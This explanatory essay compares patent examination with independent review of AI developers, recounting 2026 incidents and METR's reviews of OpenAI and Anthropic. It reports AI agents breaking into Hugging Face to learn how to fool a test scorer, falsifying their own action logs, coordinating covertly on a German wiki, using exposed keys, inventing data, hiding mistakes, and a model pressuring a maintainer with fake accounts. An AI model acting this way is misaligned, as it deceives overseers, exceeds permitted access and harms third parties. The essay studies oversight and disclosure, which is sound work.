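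Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, announced that the company had detected and stopped an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents and had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19 an alert about OpenAI's own network led to an investigation, and on July 20 the two companies realized they had been tracing the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

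OpenAI admitted its role within about a day of discovering it. It deserves some credit for that, although it could hardly have stayed anonymous for long, because Hugging Face had already found one of OpenAI's network addresses while investigating.

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" and credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems. The quoted claim is accurate for the activity on OpenAI's own network, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking another company, which it had not.

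The technical report, published on August 26, was much franker. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared service, which OpenAI rebuilt. The leaders handling the problem did not understand the message board's significance, and testing resumed on July 7.

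The technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says they "should" have. The summary also says that OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had not been running its monitors on these tests.

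### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which came out the same day as OpenAI's report, confirmed which models were involved. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

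The investigators disagreed with OpenAI's first account, given in July, that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any of their tasks. But they had read about the test online and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got its answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

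The correction matters to anyone who reads system cards because a developer can hide an answer key, but agents that try to deceive the scorer could undermine almost any test. OpenAI's August account also describes the agents' worries about the scorer, though it calls looking up solutions online a main cause of the incident. That account drew partly on the METR investigation, so the agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation.

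METR also reported that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had not mentioned in its July 21 statement that the agents worked together, but it described the message board at a security conference in August. The investigators found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small trials.

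OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but extended this to six days over three visits after they pointed out gaps in the data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could miss agents that used the message board but attacked nobody. OpenAI then supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had posted them. From this, they estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. This is a good way for a reviewer to check a developer's selection of evidence, but it required access to the messages as well as the transcripts.

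Several important things remained out of reach:

- They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.
- They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.
- They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behavior.
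- Their period ended on July 13, but agents were inside OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in that last week agents could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. One model active in those systems on July 19 belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release. On July 28 OpenAI had said that no model planned for release was involved "in exploiting Hugging Face". That statement remained true, but the investigators had no chance to examine the part of the episode most closely related to Astra.

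The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those agents overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not notice the agents lying, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a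 German wiki website*, objected that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) want more investigations of this kind but describe this one as constrained by limited access and capacity.

The METR report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did from July 7 to July 13, but almost no evidence of how well OpenAI handled the incident.

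### The German wiki

While these investigators worked, other researchers were searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. In late August, a group including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, puts the total at roughly 18,000 posts. The agents used the site to swap advice on cheating at tasks, getting around restrictions and hiding their activity. About half gave themselves names suggesting a link to OpenAI.

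Willison, a software developer who summarized the findings on his blog, dates the first posts on DseWiki to May 24. A moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, and created backup pages when they detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They stopped on June 22, except for one burst of activity in early July.

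Reuters broke the story on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people said that attempts to widen OpenAI's investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It added that the wiki had nothing to do with the Hugging Face incident and so did not belong in a report on it.

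Someone at OpenAI may have known about the episode more than two months before the public did. Nolan reports that the agents stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. The evidence is not strong, because Reuters reports that OpenAI employees visited repeatedly after the episode, and the agents may have stopped because a batch of tasks ended. Even if an employee did shut them down, that employee might not have told anyone senior.

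OpenAI confirmed the incident, but Nolan reports that the company did not say in its statement when it had learned of it. The company called the episode an instance of misalignment, meaning that the models had not followed human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard for reporting such events.

The comparison with earlier disclosures is partly fair. OpenAI's August 26 summary describes agents leaving messages for each other in outside systems, and includes an invented example that OpenAI calls highly representative. OpenAI researchers had also told METR that the models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May. But The Next Web argues that OpenAI was publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances. The fictional carmaker would do much the same if it told the examiner that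 some cars have heated parts but left out the article on the SUV. Outsiders have nothing to check in a general description, and the owner of a wiki can't learn from it that the strange edits came from OpenAI.

The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. It wouldn't say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it well before the Reuters story or only afterward. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

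Fortune (2026) describes another affected site, a high school teacher's chemistry wiki that agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July, posting useful links for one another. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by September 10. Most of these finds consisted of a handful of posts, much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation, and nobody had yet tied most of the sites to a particular company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

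### Failing to notice and failing to tell

| | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| **Who noticed first** | OpenAI staff saw warning signs from late May; Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems | A wiki moderator, on June 2 |
| **When OpenAI knew** | July 20 | OpenAI has not said; weeks before September 4, according to two people |
| **Who told the public** | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI admitted its role on July 21 | Outside researchers and Reuters, on September 4 |
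| **What OpenAI then said** | A short statement, followed by a detailed report on August 26 | A confirmation without the date it found out |

OpenAI's main failure before the Hugging Face breach was that staff didn't understand how much a June 27 alert mattered. The monitoring tool worked, and staff correctly traced the alert to agents using a message board. But they were like the engineer who reads about an SUV with a heated steering wheel and sees no connection with a convertible. Better monitoring and clearer rules on when to stop a test would have helped more than a duty to publish.

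If Reuters' sources are right, the wiki incident looks more like withholding, because OpenAI knew about it and didn't tell the public in August, when it had an obvious opportunity. Whether the incident was material is more debatable. Nobody has reported serious damage, and OpenAI disputed one expert's description of the agents' tampering with the site as attempted hacking. But the agents coordinated in secret on the wiki outside a cybersecurity test, which made it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face breach as a product of unusual conditions. That was relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model.

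OpenAI's statements may all have been literally true. On July 28 it said that its review had not found any other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach, "which involved a platform-level compromise". Agents posting on an open wiki would not contradict that. It isn't clear whether the people who wrote the statement knew about the wiki, but they could have written the same sentence even if they had.

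### OpenAI's reporting framework

On September 16 OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing cases of misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, explain that any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Time to public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
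| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. The company says it favors disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

The procedure might have made a difference in May. If a member of the team that saw the message board had flagged it on May 26 and reviewers had chosen the 12-day track, OpenAI would have published a report by June 11, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. To write the report, someone might also have had to work out what the agents were doing. But an employee would first have had to recognize that the behavior was worth flagging, and the staff who handled the June alert did not think it was worth stopping the test.

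The deadlines are weakest where outsiders have the most at stake. OpenAI says the slow track will generally be for complex cases involving third parties, which would probably include both the Hugging Face and wiki incidents. Some delay is sensible because a company shouldn't announce a weakness in somebody else's systems before the owner has fixed it. Legal and security obligations can also delay the details of any report. Still, OpenAI could commit to telling the affected organization within a few days and publishing a bare notice soon afterward.

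OpenAI also decides what counts as a case, which track it goes on and whether to publish it. The appeal to senior leadership would do little good if senior leaders themselves wanted to keep quiet. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the process "internal and voluntary", though a step in the right direction. Rule 56, by contrast, places the duty to disclose on the patent attorney personally, whatever the client's executives prefer.

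The company published six reports with the framework, and Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, notes that all of them concern unreleased research models or training runs. The wiki is not among them. In the six cases:

- A model related to Astra wrote instructions to ignore its normal constraints into the summaries it used to keep track of long tasks. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
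- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys, used one, and made up earnings figures when it still couldn't find the real ones.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models used an internal software repository to exchange requests and answers between training tasks that were supposed to be separate.
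- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services, despite instructions to use only local files.

These are real admissions. The instructions to hide mistakes are especially damaging because they concern a model the public already uses, and an outsider would have had little chance of finding them. The reports don't show whether OpenAI can meet its deadlines, because it published all six on the day it announced the deadlines. The earliest incident dates from October 2025, about 11 months earlier. Later reports will be a better test if OpenAI gives the date an employee first flagged each case.

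### What other developers admitted

OpenAI had already volunteered bad news in July, when it published a candid report on an internal model that behaved badly enough for the company to take it offline while it built new safeguards. The blogger thezvi praised the report. OpenAI did not share it from its official social media account, reportedly because it feared people would see it as hype.

Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked into three organizations during testing, and Axios reports that Meta made a similar admission about real-world systems in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Publicity around one incident seems to have brought others into the open, for at least two plausible reasons. The companies may have searched their records after they saw what had happened at OpenAI, which would mean they had failed to detect the incidents earlier. Or they may already have known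 and found it easier to speak after a rival had, which would mean they had delayed disclosure.

These cases don't reliably show how often developers report their own incidents, because the result depends on how the cases are counted. If the Hugging Face breach and the wiki are counted alongside OpenAI's six reports, outsiders were first in two of eight cases, or 25 percent. If each of the volunteers' 14 websites is counted as a separate case, the figure rises above 70 percent, even though nobody has traced most of those sites to OpenAI.

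The known cases were also unusually easy to find. Hugging Face had its own security team and a good reason to warn its users. DseWiki kept a public record of every edit, and many of the agents had put OpenAI's name in their own names. Outsiders have nothing to find when agents leave messages on a private file-sharing service or never get past the developer's own network. A company could therefore have no publicly known incidents because its models behave well, because it monitors them badly, or because it doesn't disclose incidents.

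## How independent reviewers get evidence of their own

The comparison between patent examination and AI safety review is weakest on access to evidence. A patent examiner who distrusts an applicant's list of prior art can search public sources without the applicant's help, but an AI reviewer needs the developer's consent to see most of the useful evidence, such as test records, unreleased versions and logs of what the model did inside the company.

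Like reviewers of AI developers, patent examiners sometimes depend on the party under review for evidence. An examiner can't find the carmaker's unpublished test report on heated steering wheels, and has to demand it or hope the carmaker discloses it under the duty of candor.

### Few findings or little access

A reviewer who adds nothing to a developer's report may have found it complete, or may not have had enough access to check it. Suppose two developers each have a model with 20 serious faults. Developer A lets reviewers into its offices, and Developer B lets them test only the public product.

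| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the developer reports | 18 | 10 |
| Faults it leaves out | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that reviewers find each omitted fault | 50% | 10% |
| **Faults reviewers add, on average** | **1** | **1** |

Someone who counted only the faults reviewers added would think the two reports equally complete, although Developer B left out five times as many faults. If Developer B gave its reviewers the same access as Developer A, they would add five faults on average, and Developer B would look worse. A developer judged by this count therefore has a reason to limit reviewers' access.

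Limits on testing can also hide a fault that more testing would reveal. In the invented safety case on biological weapons, the filter misses 0.8 percent of dangerous requests. A reviewer who can send only 200 such requests has about a 20 percent chance of seeing no failures. A reviewer who saw none could say with 95 percent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1.5 percent. With 5,000 requests, the reviewer would expect to see 40 failures.

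Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how often outsiders can query a released model may prevent statistically significant results, and that the product's safeguards may hide what the model itself can do.

### What each level of access can test

The same safety case shows which claims a reviewer can check with different kinds of access.

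| Access | What a reviewer can test | What the reviewer still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether the filter stops dangerous requests, and whether a banned user can open a new account | What the model could do without the filter |
| Pre-release interface | How the model answers, while the developer can still change or delay the release | How the developer trained the model and uses it internally |
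| Version without safeguards | How much the model would help a novice if the filter failed | Whether the filter works |
| Internal documents | Whether the published 99.2 percent leaves out worse results | Problems nobody wrote down |
| Staff and live systems | Whether alarms go off, and whether anyone acts on them | Whatever the developer keeps off limits |

When the public product refuses a dangerous request, a reviewer often can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked it. The difference matters if somebody later finds a way around the safeguards or steals the model. A reviewer can settle the question more directly by testing a version that answers everything. Charnock and colleagues add that seeing a model's written reasoning can help reviewers distinguish refusal from inability.

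Most outside evaluators get black-box access, meaning they can send the model requests and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's internal calculations and train it further. Further training is one way to check whether a model has an ability that ordinary questions don't bring out.

Reviewers would be most likely to find the engineer's message about the 300 requests that got past the filter in a rarely spoken language by reading internal documents. Access to staff and live systems can reveal a different kind of failure. Testing OpenAI's models would not have shown that its on-call staff would see an alert in June and let the test continue.

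A reviewer may have the access listed in a later row of the table but lack the access in an earlier one. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach worked in OpenAI's offices but could not run the main model involved. Reviewers who can read every document but cannot run tests of their own have to trust the developer's measurements.

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that information about a filter's weaknesses would help attackers if it leaked. A reviewer who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible words may be able to work out its size and design. Reviewers who work with several companies could also pass know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. That seems plausible, but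 voluntary access will probably stay narrower than the public would like, because the developer would suffer much of the harm from a leak while the public gets much of the benefit of a better review.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show in unusual detail what an outsider can do with private documents. Anthropic redacts text from the public versions if it could help people misuse a model, or if it is commercially sensitive and has too little public benefit to publish, but some outside reviewers can read the full text. For METR's first review, in 2025, Anthropic also supplied a critique by its Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold.

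The next review concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. Anthropic argued that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was "very low but not negligible". It considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It also gave four general arguments that the model was neither inclined nor able to do such things.

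METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades the reasoning and the presentation of evidence separately from whether METR agrees with each claim. METR read the five redacted passages and asked more than two dozen questions. It agreed with the overall conclusion and agreed or mostly agreed about all eight routes to a catastrophe, but it found significant problems in the reasoning about three of them. It was also uncertain about one of the four general arguments, that the model very likely could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model could recognize artificial test scenarios, in which case good behavior in them would prove little.

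METR had some evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's account of its own tests. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the setups and the checks for cheating differed.

Most of the other new facts came from Anthropic's private answers, and they didn't all point the same way:

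- Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks, but that staff had done a basic check of these. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.
- Anthropic said that its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR worried slightly less about that ability but became slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

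Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review. METR then dropped two significant objections, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already resolved. It published reviews of both versions and recommends the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it (METR, 2026). Publishing both lets readers see what the review changed, much as a patent's file shows the claims before and after a rejection.

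### The survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether its models could automate research. Anthropic concluded that the risk of this causing a catastrophe was very low. Its main evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked the necessary ability was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

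Three employees initially thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR said the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer, and expected Anthropic to correct its report.

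The correction was small, but nobody could have made it from the published report. A reviewer put the missing answer on the public record, as an examiner does with a citation. Unlike most examiner citations, the answer came from the organization under review.

METR considered the design of the survey a bigger problem. The most negative answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could do the job, the survey would have looked just as reassuring as if they had all thought the chance was zero. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

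METR (2026) writes in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR gave some weight to the fact that people had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible for a judgment made after release. But a reviewer who had to decide before release, as a patent examiner has to decide before a patent is granted, would not have had this evidence.

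Both reviews show that a careful outsider can find errors and weak arguments when the developer cooperates. They are much weaker evidence about how METR would fare with a developer trying to deceive it, since METR had no independent way to check many of the private answers. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either review, but it didn't, and the only redaction was the rewording of a minor point in the sabotage review.

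### Building the opposing case

Someone writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for evidence to support it. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this criticism of safety cases in older industries. A more careful survey would not fix this weakness.

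Anthropic's survey shows how the bias can arise without anyone lying. Anthropic told participants that the survey was one of its main ways of ruling a danger level in or out. It put the crucial question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. It then followed up only with the five employees who had given worrying answers, which could lower the number of worried employees but not raise it. Some of the other 11 might have become more worried if Anthropic had questioned them in the same way. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

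One remedy is to make someone responsible for arguing that the system is unsafe. Patent examiners already have a somewhat similar role, because they have to justify every rejection. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team does similar work inside the company. Its members know the systems well, but as employees they are not independent of the company.

Outsiders can also start from a danger rather than from the developer's argument. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. METR used its own tests of models that developers had shared, private information from those developers, and public research, including system cards. A reviewer who works this way is less likely to overlook a danger just because the developer left it out.

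A critic needs good evidence to build a strong opposing case. If a developer gives a critic access only to the public product, the critic may build a weak case, and the developer can then advertise that its model survived hostile review. Critics have biases too, especially if people judge them by how many faults they find. A patent applicant can answer the examiner and appeal to judges. METR and Anthropic could answer each other by exchanging drafts, but nobody had the job of settling any disagreement between them.

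### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In their paper on such assessments, Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They argue that it can be more secure than remote access because the sensitive material stays in the building.

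METR carried out the first exercise of this kind at an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, and that none severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. The exercise also produced examples of covert attacks that Anthropic could use to improve its monitoring.

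These vulnerabilities resemble examiner citations much more closely than the missing survey answer does, because the reviewer found them and Anthropic had not known about them. But a patent's readers can look up what the examiner found, whereas Anthropic received a 26-page report on the pilot and only some of METR's staff received even a redacted version. Publishing a guide to evading a company's monitors would be reckless, but outsiders have to take METR's word that the problems weren't severe.

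The terms have since become more generous. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic provides equipment and office space and can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR had said in its earlier reviews that it wanted to replace the general veto with a right to redact.

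Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI had already let investigators from METR and Redwood Research into its offices, on narrower terms, after the Hugging Face breach.

| | Anthropic pilot, March | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers** | One person from METR | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research | Six people from METR |
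| **Scope** | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Agents' behavior during the Hugging Face breach | Risk assessments with employee-like access |
| **Publication** | Short public summary; full report to Anthropic | METR published a report | METR publishes its assessments |
| **Developer's control** | Only some METR staff got a redacted copy of the full report | Could redact non-public information | No veto; can require some redactions |

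The right to publish is more useful when reviewers have a broad scope. A reviewer who may look only at monitoring can write a frank report on it and still miss a problem with how the company trains its models. Charnock and colleagues want reviewers to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to get any further information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a note wherever a redaction affects a conclusion. Reviewers who followed this advice could also list the requests that the developer refused, which would help readers tell whether the reviewers found no problems or were kept from looking for them.

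Unlike patent applicants, AI developers still choose who reviews them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. That deals with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a reviewer still needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. Good access also doesn't guarantee a good review. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks reviewers' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

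### Conclusions without most of the evidence

In November METR published an early result of its deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and the report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

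Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a better reason than embarrassment, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could also speed up the race that worries many safety researchers. But the reason also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers can't check how much of the redacted text it covers. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have read it differently.

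The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, show how much the wording can matter. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

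The public statement was defensible, but a reader could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

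Reviewers could not have made this correction without seeing the private report, so the arrangement benefited the public even though it hid most of the evidence. Readers now have to trust METR as well as Anthropic, but METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. By contrast, anyone who doubts a patent examiner's reading of the SUV article can read the article themselves.

### The dispute over Britain's access

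The UK government funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), so the institute doesn't need developers' money, but it still needs their permission to test a model before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

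A likely explanation emerged two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and both companies declined to comment. Anthropic had said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that only a set of US organizations could use the model and that the company was working with the government to give more partners access.

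The stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before the models went to partners. That is a reasonable concern about models that can break into software. It justifies testing first, but not keeping the British testers out until after a launch, which a delay can do in practice. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the request affected models the two companies launched on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The institute could test such models once they were public, but that was too late for its findings to influence the release.

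US government testing might not fill the gap for the public. The main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had worked with both companies for years. But Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in June that the center's ability to share its findings publicly appeared to be in question.

The public could lose evidence like the British institute's account of an incident in its own tests. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. AISI (2026) published an incident report and later an investigation of why the model had done it, and Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. Outsiders rarely get two accounts of the same misbehavior from organizations with different interests. The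 incident also supports some caution about who tests these models and how, because the institute had failed to keep the model's actions inside the test. It has since strengthened its security and monitoring.

By October 11, the US government had reportedly reversed course and would again let American developers give the institute early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) is a Reuters story based on a report in the Telegraph. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment. The reversal allows developers to share their models but doesn't require them to. By comparison, the European Patent Office doesn't need anyone's permission to search for an American article that would defeat an American company's application.

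## Whether submitted evidence and outside findings are used

US patent examiners receive prior art from applicants without asking, but seem to make little use of it. AI developers receive findings from outside researchers and rarely announce that they have acted on them. Researchers have counted both kinds of neglect from written records, which show much more reliably that someone used a piece of evidence than that someone ignored it.

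### What examiners do with applicants' documents

Cotropia and colleagues studied whether examiners used the documents that the law makes applicants submit. A patent's front page doesn't show this, so they took a random sample of issued patents (1,192, according to Managing IP's *Examiners' union criticises Lemley study*) and read each one's examination record. The office actions showed which documents had led to rejections and who had supplied them.

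They found, to their surprise, that examiners effectively ignored almost everything applicants submitted. *Avoiding Responsibility* (Curry 2020), a law review comment, reports that applicants supplied 76 percent of the references in the sample. Examiners used only 2 percent of these in rejections, compared with nearly 40 percent of the references they had found themselves. If examiners supplied the other 24 percent, rejections used about 1.5 references from applicants and 9.6 from examiners for every 100 in the sample, so applicants supplied about 14 percent of the references used against them. The fictional carmaker, whose own submission, a book about wagons, defeated its fabric-top claim, was unusual.

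The 2 percent figure may overstate the neglect in an ordinary application, because applicants with very long lists dominate it. Suppose 19 applicants list ten documents each, a twentieth lists 900, and examiners use one document from each list. Examiners have then used 20 documents out of 1,090, or 1.8 percent, even though they used a tenth of the list in 19 cases out of 20. The 14 percent share is stronger evidence of neglect, because unused documents don't lower it.

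A careful applicant's list might also lead to no rejections because the applicant wrote its claims to avoid the documents on it. If the carmaker had known about the SUV article from the beginning, it might have put the automatic controller in its first draft, and the article would not have led to a rejection. And the sample contains only issued patents, so it misses any applicant who gave up because of a document on its own list. Both problems would make disclosure look less useful than it was.

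The researchers' best reply is a test of documents that an examiner at the European Patent Office had already found. Lemley told Managing IP that most lawyers think European examiners search better than American ones, so these documents ought to be good. American examiners usually didn't cite them either. Applicants often get the European results only after writing their claims, so the claims are less likely to have been written to avoid those documents. Still, American examiners seem to make some use of European searches. In a sample of more than 40,000 sets of related applications, American and European rejections relied on the same documents more often once the European search report was out.

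Cotropia and colleagues also considered and rejected the explanation that examiners received too many documents. They have a point, because most applicants submit short lists, and length doesn't explain why an examiner would ignore a list of ten documents.

### The examiners' reply

Robert Budens, then president of the examiners' union, called the authors "biased" and said they should instead have asked whether the art that examiners applied was at least as good as the art that applicants submitted. The objection is fair, because an examiner who finds one article describing a convertible with a heated steering wheel does not need to combine two weaker articles from the applicant's list.

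As evidence, Budens said that applicants had very seldom submitted anything as good as what Budens found, and that the appeals board had overturned only one of Budens's decisions. The appeals record is little help in settling the dispute. Applicants appeal when an examiner refuses a claim, so the record leaves out cases where the examiner overlooked a damaging document on the applicant's list and granted the patent.

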